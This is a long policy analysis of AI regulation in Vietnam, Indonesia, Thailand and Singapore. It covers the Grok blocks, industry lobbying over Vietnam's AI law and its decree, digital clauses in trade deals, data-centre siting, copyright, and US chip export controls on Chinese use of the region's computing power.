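It is much harder to show that the blocks changed the product. xAI announced its new limits four days after Indonesia acted, but also two days after Britain opened its investigation and on the day California announced one. Britain can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and California is home to much of the industry. Any of these actions, or the bad publicity, could have been decisive. The timing shows only that the Southeast Asian blocks were an early part of a global reaction.

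The form of the changes is better evidence of leverage. The editing ban applied to every user, so people in countries that had taken no action also benefited. The limit on generating new images followed local law, so a country could get it only if such images were illegal there. Under the second kind of measure, a strict country changes the service only for its own residents. Such limits are a small burden for a developer, so they are easy to obtain and unlikely to spread.

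Grok was also an easy target because Indonesians who lost it could switch to ChatGPT or Gemini the same day, and the ministry could block the chatbot without blocking X. Blocking the Californian developer's API would do far more damage if Jakarta's banks and hospitals had built their services on it, because those services would fail too. The ministry therefore has more leverage over a consumer product with good substitutes than over a model that the economy depends on. Even a block on a consumer product is incomplete, since users can usually get round it with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country.

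### The same powers and political speech

The main objection to these powers is that governments also use them against critics. All four countries offer examples:

- **Vietnam:** In early 2020 state telecoms companies took Facebook's local servers offline for about seven weeks, until it agreed to restrict more posts that the government considered hostile to the state. In May 2025 the government ordered providers to block the messaging service Telegram, which it accused of failing to cooperate against illegal content, including anti-state material.
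- **Thailand:** In August 2020 Facebook blocked Thai users' access to a group of about a million members that discussed the monarchy. The digital minister had threatened to prosecute the company for ignoring takedown orders.
- **Singapore:** In 2023 the government had internet providers block the news site Asia Sentinel, which had not complied with an order to publish a correction under Singapore's law on online falsehoods.
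- **Indonesia:** In 2019 the government throttled and then cut internet access in Papua during protests. Journalists later challenged the law behind such blocking, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in 2021.

Indonesia has also blocked sites for failing to register, without any allegation of harmful content. On 30 July 2022 the ministry blocked eight unregistered sites, including PayPal, Yahoo and the games service Steam. PayPal's customers briefly lost access to their money. Individuals and civil society groups sued the minister in Jakarta's administrative court, and the International Commission of Jurists (2023), a human rights organisation, intervened in the case.

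Political control of a chatbot would be harder to notice than any of these cases. When a state removes a post, the person who wrote it knows and can complain. If the Californian developer quietly trained its model to avoid questions about Papua, an Indonesian student would see only a vague answer and might assume that there was little to say. The four-hour rule for content "likely to threaten public order" would give the ministry a legal basis for demanding such a change. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any of the four governments ordering a frontier developer to change its model's political answers, though a private order would leave no such record.

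Defenders of the powers reply that slow procedures also hurt people. A woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude image of her gains little from a ruling a year later, and Britain's investigation of X shows how long a ruling can take. Ofcom, the British regulator, is cautious because it can block a site only through a court and considers blocking a serious interference with freedom of expression, to be sought rarely.

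A state can act quickly and still have safeguards if it blocks first and justifies the order soon afterwards. The ministry could publish each order with its reasons, limit urgent blocks to a closed list of harms such as child abuse images, and have a court review them within days. Court review alone is not enough. Thailand's blocking procedure already requires a court, and this has not protected discussion of the monarchy. What the law prohibits matters at least as much as who signs the order. The 2022 block on PayPal would not have survived such a review, but the Grok block probably would have, because the harm was severe, the ministry had evidence of it and the restriction ended after 22 days.

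## Trade agreements and industry lobbying

xAI made its promises to Indonesia and Malaysia after they had blocked its chatbot. Companies more often try to change a rule while officials are still writing it, through trade associations or through their own government's trade negotiators. Vietnam is the best-documented case in the region, because several drafts of its AI law are public and so are some of the companies' requests.

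### Vietnam's AI law, draft by draft

Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology published its first draft of an AI law in late September 2025, about a month after the government asked for one. According to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law*, the draft put duties on makers of general-purpose models, including frontier developers. Serious violations could bring fines based on a company's global revenue. *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control* (Yoo and Dinh, 2025) reported that every foreign provider would need a legal representative in Vietnam, which went further than EU law.

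The more detailed National Assembly draft of 10 October would have required the Californian developer to assess each model's risks, publish basic information about its abilities and limits, and give documentation to the companies building on it. A model could count as posing "systemic risk" if it affected many sectors or users, if its scale or computing power passed a government threshold, or if a national AI commission designated it. Its developer would then have had to run adversarial tests, which deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously, and protect the model against cyberattack. If the model had passed the threshold or had a wide enough impact, the developer would also have had to notify the authorities before release. Officials could have banned a model that broke these rules from the Vietnamese market.

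Almost none of this survived. The biggest changes came in a late November draft, described in Dinh's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* (2025) and MLex's *Vietnam removes data localization requirements in new draft AI law* (2025).

| Provision | September and October 2025 | Late November 2025 | Law of 10 December 2025 and Decree 142 of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
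| Local presence of foreign providers | September: a legal representative for all. 10 October: a legal entity or agent for high-risk systems, a representative or contact point for medium-risk ones | A contact point for high-risk systems; a legal representative only where certification is mandatory | Much the same as November |
| Data localisation | Business groups were already objecting to it in October | Removed for foreign providers of high-risk systems | None in the AI law |
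| Registration | High-risk systems in a national database before launch | Removed for foreign providers | Notice of medium-risk and high-risk classifications before launch |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Documentation and risk assessment, plus testing and security for systemic risk | Reduced | Models outside the risk classification unless they are part of a specific system |
| Fines based on global revenue | In the September draft, absent on 10 October | Up to 2% for repeat violations involving prohibited systems | Left to the government, with no schedule yet |

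The October draft would also have made providers and deployers of high-risk systems liable for damage unless they proved they had fully managed the risks. It would have required them to carry insurance or an equivalent guarantee. The enacted law puts that liability on the deployer first.

The drafts shifted both for and against the companies. Drafters dropped the revenue-based fine and restored it within two months. The rule on representatives covered all foreign providers in September, only high-risk ones in the National Assembly draft of 6 October, and medium-risk ones again four days later. Officials were evidently still making up their minds, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular letter caused any one change.

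### What companies had asked for

BSA, the software trade association, filed comments on 20 October 2025 asking the government to eliminate data localisation, concentrate duties on high-risk systems, distinguish between developers and deployers, and allow an adequate transition after publishing the detailed rules. Five weeks later, the localisation duty had been removed.

The law firm Lexcomm (2025) asked the drafters to require classification and assessment only for systems that were on the Prime Minister's high-risk list or likely to be added to it, so that companies offering thousands of models and systems worldwide would not have to assess all of them. Under the enacted rules, only listed systems are high-risk, but providers still have to classify the rest and notify the ministry of medium-risk ones.

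The sequence fits a story in which companies asked and Hanoi gave way. There are at least four other explanations for the same changes:

- **Domestic critics:** Vietnam's own chamber of commerce commented on the draft in October, and Nam Anh (2025), in *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted*, reported that many National Assembly deputies wanted changes too, though mostly on matters such as the AI fund and the protection of vulnerable groups.
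- **A shorter law:** The October draft had 56 articles and the enacted law has 35, according to People's Army Newspaper's *N.A. passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence*. The Assembly left much of the detail to decrees, so some duties may have gone in the general trimming.
- **Europe's example:** On 19 November the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI Act, six days before the lighter Vietnamese draft became public. Drafters who had borrowed from Brussels had a reason to reconsider.
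- **Trade talks:** In late October, Vietnam and the United States agreed on a framework for a trade agreement that would include digital trade.

The strongest evidence that lobbying alone does not explain the AI law comes from the cybersecurity law, which the Assembly passed on the same day. BSA had asked the government to keep data localisation out of that law too, as Dinh (2025) reported in *Vietnam advised to ease up data localization requirements in new cybersecurity law*. It passed with strict localisation rules, according to Dinh's *Vietnam pairs first AI law with sweeping digital, IP and cybersecurity reforms* (2025). BSA therefore made the same request about both laws but got what it asked for only in the AI law. The most likely reason is that the ministry responsible for the AI law wants to attract technology companies, while the cybersecurity law matters most to the police. If so,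 lobbying worked where officials already had a reason to agree.

The cut in duties on model makers matters most to frontier developers, but it is the change least clearly linked to an industry request. BSA's summary of its October comments does not mention general-purpose models. Companies may well have raised the subject in meetings, but the public documents don't show it.

### The implementing decree

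The argument resumed in February 2026, when the ministry consulted on the draft decree. BSA (2026) complained that the consultation lasted six days, including a weekend. BSA's requests were specific enough to compare with the decree the Prime Minister signed on 30 April.

| BSA's request in February | What Decree 142 provides |
|---|---|
| Drop the contact point for all foreign providers, or limit it to high-risk systems | Contact point for high-risk systems only |
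| Allow at least 72 hours, instead of 24, for the first report on an incident involving a high-risk system | 72 hours in emergencies, otherwise five working days |
| Make deployers report incidents, not providers | Providers still report |
| Accept notice of a classification at launch or up to five working days later | Notice still due before launch |
| Allow 12 to 18 months after the implementing rules appear | No general transition for new systems |

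The wider contact-point rule was the local operations requirement that Digital Policy Alert lists as dropped. The ministry might have dropped it even without the companies' request, because the law already limited the contact point to high-risk systems, which gave the ministry's own lawyers a good reason to remove the wider rule.

The change from 24 to 72 hours is better evidence of influence, since BSA proposed 72 hours. But officials looking for a longer period might have chosen that figure anyway, because it is also the usual deadline for reporting data breaches in European law.

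An earlier version of the decree exempted first violations from fines during the transition, but the final text did not. In May, BSA and four other American business groups wrote to the Prime Minister to ask for the exemption to be restored (BSA, *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation*, 2026). They also asked for 18 to 24 months for new systems to comply, and for general-purpose AI not to be classified as high-risk or even medium-risk unless it has a specific risky use.

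Vietnam published its list of high-risk AI systems in August. According to Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, the draft list had worried AI companies more than anything else. The final list has no entry for general-purpose models, and most entries apply only when no person reviews the decision, which is close to what the letter had asked for. The groups had also objected to numerical limits, but the entry on bank lending still depends on loan size. Newly launched systems on the list got a little over six months to comply, while the groups had wanted 18 to 24.

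The letter asks officials to keep the most capable general models out of the higher categories, but one of its arguments works against this. The groups say that officials should judge systems by their capabilities and actual use, and a regulator who took capabilities seriously would start with those models. The groups also call thresholds based on computing power imprecise, which is fair, because developers can often get the same ability from a smaller model. Judging only by intended use makes sense for a loan-scoring tool, but less so for a model that can find software vulnerabilities whatever its maker intended.

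### The request for an 18-month delay

On 27 February 2026, two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium. It cited an 18-month pause in the EU and a 12-month pause in South Korea (CCIA, 2026). It also argued that Vietnam still needed to build its capacity to assess systems, and that uncertainty could keep companies out of the market.

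Vietnam did not grant the moratorium. The law gives existing systems a grace period of one year, or 18 months in three sectors. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) mentions these grace periods alongside CCIA's request, but they were not a response to it, because the National Assembly had already put them in the law in December.

Events supported part of CCIA's case, as the government had not yet issued the decree or the high-risk list in March. The case was strongest for certification, which needs state-licensed assessors, and weaker for an ordinary chatbot, whose provider has to prepare only a short dossier and an online notice.

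In practice, companies got much of the delay they had asked for. The law had no working portal for its first six months, and as of early December it appears to have no schedule of fines for missed filings. Small firms that ignore the law gain more from this than large developers, which have lawyers and reputations to protect and will probably file anyway. Large developers would be better off with a formal moratorium, because officials can still suspend a system.

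Kashyap accepts that governments may need to postpone AI laws but argues that the banks and hospitals buying AI should not wait. They could demand the supplier's test results and known limitations, then run their own tests in the local language. This would restore some of what Vietnam's October draft had required of model makers, but a Hanoi hospital would have to negotiate for it in its contract.

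### Digital clauses in trade agreements

A trade agreement can require a government to keep its rules within limits that an industry association can only ask for. The United States has sought such commitments from Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand in return for lower tariffs. As of early December 2026, only the agreement with Indonesia is confirmed as signed, and none is confirmed as in force.

| Instrument | Main digital terms | Status |
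|---|---|---|
| US–Indonesia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade | Recognition of US data protection as adequate; limits on digital taxes | Signed February 2026; entry into force unconfirmed |
| US–Vietnam framework | A promise to finalise commitments on digital trade, services and investment | Joint statement of October 2025; no signed agreement confirmed |
| US–Thailand framework | No digital services taxes; data transfers for business | Joint statement of October 2025; no signed agreement confirmed |
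| ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Data flows, digital payments and cooperation on AI | Ministers announced substantial conclusion in October 2025 and planned to sign in 2026; signature unconfirmed |
| Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP) | Limits on data localisation and on demands for source code | In force for Singapore since December 2018 and Vietnam since January 2019 |

#### Indonesia

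Indonesia's promise to recognise American data protection as adequate matters most to the Californian developer because it would open the simplest route for transferring personal data out of the country. In a July 2025 joint statement, Indonesia also agreed to remove the customs categories that would have let it charge duties on software downloads.

The United States used a common template for these agreements. In the version signed in October 2025, Malaysia also agreed not to impose digital taxes that discriminate against American companies or demand source code as a condition of doing business. A country could still apply an ordinary value-added tax to chatbot subscriptions, because local companies charge it too.

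Signing the agreement does not by itself change what an Indonesian regulator may do, because both sides must first complete their domestic procedures. One reason to sign also weakened in the month of the signing, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of President Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The United States has other legal grounds for tariffs, so some pressure remains, but Indonesia could reasonably ask what it was still getting in return.

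#### Vietnam and Thailand

A framework statement is a political promise that no court or trade panel can enforce. Vietnam's is also vague, since it leaves the digital commitments for later. The American business groups still relied on it in their May letter, which argued that burdensome AI rules would create "avoidable friction" for American suppliers. The letter cited no finished agreement, which suggests that none existed then.

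Thailand's commitments are more concrete. They would be in tension with Section 50 of its draft AI Act, which would let a committee require some AI systems to process data inside the country. Thai officials could try to reconcile the two by limiting the section to a few national security uses.

#### Commitments already in force

Vietnam and Singapore already accept limits on their data and software rules under the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain. A member generally may not require companies from other members to keep their computing facilities on its territory, or demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling it. There are exceptions for legitimate public policy and essential security, which Vietnam would surely invoke for its cybersecurity law. It is less clear whether the source code ban covers a request made after a serious AI incident,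 because such a request may not be a condition of sale.

The agreement gives the Californian developer little direct help because the United States is not a member and only governments can bring disputes. A Singapore subsidiary might qualify for protection, but Singapore would have to decide that the subsidiary's problem justified bringing a dispute against Vietnam.

#### The OECD

Indonesia is also trying to join the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that reviews a candidate's laws before admitting it. In May 2026, while Indonesia was still a candidate, Torres and Llewellyn (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce called its AI governance one of the most visible tests of the bid. They want rules proportionate to risk, regular talks with industry, and regulatory sandboxes before broad implementation.

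The OECD's AI principles are not binding and are loose enough to allow either strict or light rules. The Chamber is therefore linking its preferred version to Indonesia's existing goal of joining the OECD. Existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one, so the United States would have a veto. But the accession process can also lead to stricter rules. For example, reviewers of Indonesia's privacy law could hardly overlook the lack of a data protection authority.

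### Bargaining or giving way

One reading is that governments are bargaining, trading away rules they value less for data centres, cheap access to good models and lower tariffs. Vietnam's choices fit this reading well. It dropped the legal representative requirement for ordinary chatbots, which would have annoyed companies and protected few people. It kept what its security officials cared about, including the cybersecurity law's localisation rules and the power to require important applications to run on national infrastructure. It also kept the requirement to notify before launch, despite repeated requests to relax it.

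The duties on general-purpose models fit less well. Since August 2025 the EU has required the makers of such models to keep much of the same documentation, so a frontier developer could have reused its European files in Vietnam. Dropping the duties saved those companies little, and Vietnam lost a legal right to information about models that many of its businesses will depend on. If Vietnam dropped them as part of a bargain, it was a poor one. It may equally have judged that its officials could not do much with the files, as is true of regulators in most countries.

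The other reading is that governments are losing room to regulate, and the best evidence for it comes from Indonesia. An independent authority should decide whether American law adequately protects Indonesians' data, but Indonesia promised to treat that protection as adequate before it had created the authority. If the agreement enters into force, the authority will have little choice on one of its most important decisions, and a later government that disagreed would have to reopen a trade deal to change it.

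That difference in reversibility matters more than the number of concessions. Vietnam's National Assembly could restore the October duties by amending its own law, and might do so after a serious incident. Juwita reported in June that American companies were lobbying in Jakarta. Such lobbying can shape a presidential regulation, but a later president could replace that regulation. Commitments to another government last longer, and officials often make them to help textile or palm oil exports, in negotiations where AI is a minor item.

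## Chips, data centres and the location of training

A Californian developer could train its next model in Oregon, Bangkok or Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and sell the same chatbot afterwards. If Southeast Asian rules attract or repel frontier developers, they should therefore have the largest effect on where those developers train their models.

### What a training run needs

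The thousands of chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so developers put them on one site or on a few sites with very fast links. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the biggest clusters have since passed 100,000 chips. A 100,000-chip cluster draws roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling and networking.

The supply of electricity matters more to developers than its price. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a 150-megawatt cluster would use about US$130 million of electricity a year. Its chips, at about US$30,000 each, would cost US$3 billion. If the chips last five years, a six-month wait for a grid connection wastes about US$300 million of their value, while halving the electricity price would save only US$65 million a year. Developers therefore look first for chips they can get and a site that already has power and land.

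Tax has a smaller, less direct effect. A training run earns no income by itself, so a corporate tax exemption benefits the data centre's owner, who may pass some of it on as lower rent. Security concerns can also discourage developers from using an unfamiliar site, because anyone who copies the model's parameters gets the result of the whole run.

Serving users is easier to spread over many sites than training, because each request needs only a small group of chips. A signal from Jakarta to Oregon and back takes about a fifth of a second, which hardly matters for text but is noticeable in a spoken conversation. Data localisation rules and having banks as customers also give developers reasons to serve people from inside the region. The same servers can be used for training and for serving users, so a company that opens a data centre in Bangkok may have no plans to train there.

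### Copyright law follows the copy

Singapore's training-data exception could be another reason to choose a site there, but it covers only copying done in Singapore. The location of copying mattered in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the English High Court decided in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it accepted by the trial that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. The judge therefore did not decide whether the training was lawful, and Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* found that the judgment gave very little clarity on the question.

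Getty's remaining copyright claim was about the finished model. British law also restricts importing and dealing in infringing copies, and an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have been an infringement. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's parameters met this test (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). If the judge had agreed, training abroad would have given little protection to anyone selling in Britain, because the court would have treated the training as if it had happened there. She rejected the argument because the model did not store copies of Getty's images (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

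Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The court appears not to have ruled by early December, and Pinsent Masons expects the appeal to leave several questions open (*Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

Suppose the Californian developer collects its text and trains its model in Singapore, meets the exception's conditions, and then installs the model on servers in London. Under the High Court's reasoning, British copyright owners have no claim over the training. If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's argument, they may have one, because Britain's own exception does not cover commercial analysis. Singapore's exception would then protect the developer in Singapore but not in Britain, one of its larger markets.

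A developer that prepares its dataset in Singapore but trains in Oregon could try to avoid American copyright law by streaming the text a little at a time, so that no lasting copy exists in the United States. An American appeals court held in 2008 that a buffer lasting 1.2 seconds was too brief to count as a copy. Nobody seems to have tested that argument on model training, and relying on it would be a large risk.

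A developer that trains a model entirely in Singapore may still be exposed to EU copyright rules in two ways. First, it may be liable for the model's answers. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that an adviser to the European Union's highest court thought Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing responses. The opinion does not bind the court, but it concerns the responses users receive, regardless of where Google trained Gemini. Second, the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting European copyright law, including owners' opt-outs. The preamble to the Act extends that duty to models trained outside Europe.

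American developers also need Singapore's copyright exception less than they once feared. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, although both rulings depended on the facts of the case. The exception is more useful to European and Chinese companies that want a clear rule, but Chinese companies now have trouble getting chips in Singapore.

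### Capacity, incentives and limits

Southeast Asia is a small part of the world's data-centre market. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, more than 24 in China, and about 15 in the rest of the Asia-Pacific, including Japan, India and Australia.

National totals are less reliable, because some counts include planned buildings or exclude the halls that companies build for themselves. The capacity figures below are rounded and show only the order of magnitude. The investment figures are announced amounts that cover periods of four to 15 years and include ordinary cloud services, so adding them up would be misleading.

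| | Capacity in operation | Examples of announced investment | Main attraction | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | More than 1.4 gigawatts in 2024 | Amazon: S$12 billion for 2024 to 2028 | Networks, skilled staff, predictable law | The state rations power and land |
| Thailand | A few hundred megawatts in 2025 | Amazon: US$5 billion over 15 years. TikTok: US$3.8 billion | Tax exemption for up to eight years | US chip licences; rules still changing |
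| Indonesia | A few hundred megawatts in 2025 | Microsoft: US$1.7 billion over four years | Large home market; tax breaks in Batam | US chip licences |
| Vietnam | About 100 megawatts in 2025 | FPT, a Vietnamese company, with Nvidia: US$200 million | Lower tax and land rent for AI data centres | Electricity; US chip licences |
| Malaysia, for comparison | Between half a gigawatt and one gigawatt in 2025 | Oracle: US$6.5 billion. Microsoft: US$2.2 billion. Google: US$2 billion | Land and power close to Singapore | Local water and power; US chip licences |

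Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 because of the land and electricity they used. When it reopened applications in 2022, it made operators bid for permission to build, and in 2023 it awarded four of them about 80 megawatts in total. A later plan promised at least 300 megawatts more, and a second tender that opened in December 2025 offered at least 200 megawatts. One cluster of 100,000 H100s would use three-quarters of the capacity in that tender. A frontier developer could rent part of an existing site in Singapore, but the government is unlikely to give one company so much of a scarce supply.

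Operators that could not build in Singapore looked to neighbouring countries. Malaysia has taken most of this demand. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology companies spending billions there on huge data centres that strain local resources. The Indonesian island of Batam competes for the same customers. It has a special economic zone for digital businesses, where investors can get tax holidays and relief from import duty.

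A site in Johor or Batam can serve Singaporean users almost as quickly as one in Singapore, but under different copyright law. Indonesian law governs copies made in Batam and has no exception for AI training. Malaysia, where Johor is located, also had no equivalent of Singapore's exception in 2025. The region's growth in data centres has therefore gone largely to places where copyright law is less favourable to AI developers. This is fairly good evidence that power and land matter more than copyright in the choice of site, although limits on power in Singapore restricted operators' ability to build there.

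Thailand and Vietnam compete for data centres mainly through tax breaks. Thailand's Board of Investment can exempt a qualifying data centre from corporate income tax for up to eight years and from import duty on its equipment. Vietnam's digital technology industry law, in force since 1 January 2026, makes AI data centres eligible for the country's strongest investment incentives. Vietnam has also let foreign companies own data centres outright since 2025. That helps cloud companies, but an owner still needs a reliable electricity supply and an American licence for the chips.

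*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that companies built 16% of Southeast Asia's data centre capacity for their own use, against 48% in the United States. The rest of the region's capacity is colocation, in which an operator owns the building and tenants put their servers in it. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell who is using a site, let alone whether the tenant is training a model or serving customers.

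### The American licence

The United States sets the most important rule on where to train AI models in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced chips. US law applies to these chips even when foreigners hold them, because they contain American technology or depend on it for their manufacture. The Thai and Vietnamese governments can threaten foreign developers only with the loss of a modest market, whereas the United States can cut a data centre off from the next generation of chips.

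| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The US requires a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, wherever the companies operate |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which leaves doubt about the 2023 requirement |
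| January 2026 | BIS revises how it reviews licences for certain chips sold to China |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that the 2023 requirement still applies |
| 19 November 2026 | A new rule adds licences for four Southeast Asian countries and for renting chips to Chinese companies |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale to get a licence |

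Between May 2025 and May 2026, it was unclear whether the 2023 licence requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) treats it as having applied all along, and CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the ambiguity to the retreat from the Diffusion Rule. A chip industry source quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) estimated that companies exported hundreds of thousands of chips while the requirement was in doubt.

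Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy chips could usually still rent them. Under earlier BIS guidance, renting out chips could require a licence only if the supplier knew that the resulting model would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the new rule closes most of this gap. The rule requires a licence to supply or transfer chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the recipient will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

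Computing power counts as significant if it totals more than 12 million on a US performance scale. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or a little over 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Meta's 16,000-chip cluster for Llama 3 would be about 21 times the limit. Splitting a customer's work among several linked data centres doesn't avoid the limit, because the rule counts their computing power together.

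The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The table applies the rule to some typical cases.

| Situation | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| The Californian developer installs new Nvidia chips in Bangkok for its own use | No, if it qualifies as a US-headquartered buyer |
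| A Singaporean cloud company buys new chips to rent to local banks | Yes |
| The same company gives a Beijing laboratory the use of 1,000 H100s | Yes, because 1,000 is above the limit |
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys advanced chips | Yes, as under the 2023 rule |
| A French laboratory rents chips already installed in Singapore | Apparently not |
| The Californian developer installs new chips in Hanoi | Probably, if Vietnam is still in Country Group D:1 |

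Country Group D:1 is a US list of countries that raise national security concerns. The new rule restores licence requirements for the whole group. Vietnam was on the list in 2025 and has asked Washington to remove it. If it is still listed, a Vietnamese site may be harder for an American developer to use than a Thai one, because the exemption for American buyers applies to the five named countries.

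The new rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting the parameters of advanced models. The Californian developer can now train in Oregon and install its model in Singapore or Jakarta to serve users there without a licence under those controls. This makes it even easier to keep training in the United States and use the region only to serve users.

The details may change. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January. Washington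 could also go further, as lawmakers want to add more export controls to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

The four governments have little say in U.S. AI export controls. Singapore was reviewing the U.S. rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Wen argues that part of the region's appeal has been its willingness to do business with both Washington and Beijing. That neutrality will be expensive for a data-centre operator in Thailand if it has to choose between its Chinese tenants and its supply of Nvidia chips.

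### Smuggled chips and rented chips

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors alleged that the men had lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers. The government valued the servers at about US$390 million, and some of them went on to Malaysia. Singapore does not directly enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors based the case on the alleged lie. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with illegally sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips.

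Renting computing power is different, because the chips stay where they are and the customer uses them over the internet. Until the November rule, it was mostly legal. The customer may still need to move its data physically, and Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) mentions reports of people carrying suitcases of storage drives abroad to train on rented servers. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 drives and used about 300 servers. If each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, together they would have more than three times the computing power that the new rule allows without a licence.

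Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows why the two can be hard to tell apart. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of internal records covering about US$13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025. The total includes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it is much larger than the value of the hardware. A Singapore unit of Alibaba appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell capacity until 2028.

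*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis reporting that Megaspeed bought more than US$4 billion of Nvidia chips, with Alibaba as its main customer and financial backer. Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed. The records analysed are strong evidence that Alibaba, a Chinese frontier developer, arranged to use many advanced chips outside China. They do not show that any of the chips went to China, or what Alibaba trained on them.

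Sales figures are a poor guide to where chips are. Faisal reports that sales billed to Singapore made up nearly a quarter of Nvidia's quarterly revenue by last summer. Nvidia says that customers use Singapore for invoicing and that most of the goods go elsewhere. Deliveries to Singapore were under 2% of revenue in Nvidia's 2025 financial year.

### Chinese training in the region

Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented capacity abroad makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026. About two-thirds of Chinese demand for such capacity goes to Southeast Asia, which implies that the region supplies around 15% of China's computing power.

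Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is above 45%. The four-country share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. The New York Times analysis counted buildings rather than megawatts and found a similar proportion, with Chinese owners or customers at 29 of 85 large data centres in the same countries.

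It is less certain whether Chinese companies use this capacity to train their leading models. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Reuters account carried by DZRH News, *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025). The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. ForkLog's *Chinese Tech Giants Shift AI Training Overseas Amid Chip Restrictions* adds that offshore training had risen steadily since the United States tightened restrictions on chip sales in April 2025, that Chinese firms did not run the data centres, and that DeepSeek was not among the companies involved.

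The accounts differ on the hardware. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) describes the servers as using the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China and that Washington barred from export there in April 2025. It is more plausible that the H20 ban prompted the move than that the servers use H20s, because a company renting outside China would normally choose a faster chip.

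The Chinese companies' behaviour supports the report. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Chinese AI companies tried to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad in November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive raised fears of new limits, and that smaller laboratories were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. Faisal reports that after the rule came out, Tencent's president told investors the rule would reduce Chinese companies' access to advanced computing power and slow their next models. Tencent had little reason to tell investors this if it weren't true, but its president was describing computing power in general, including what is used to serve users and run experiments.

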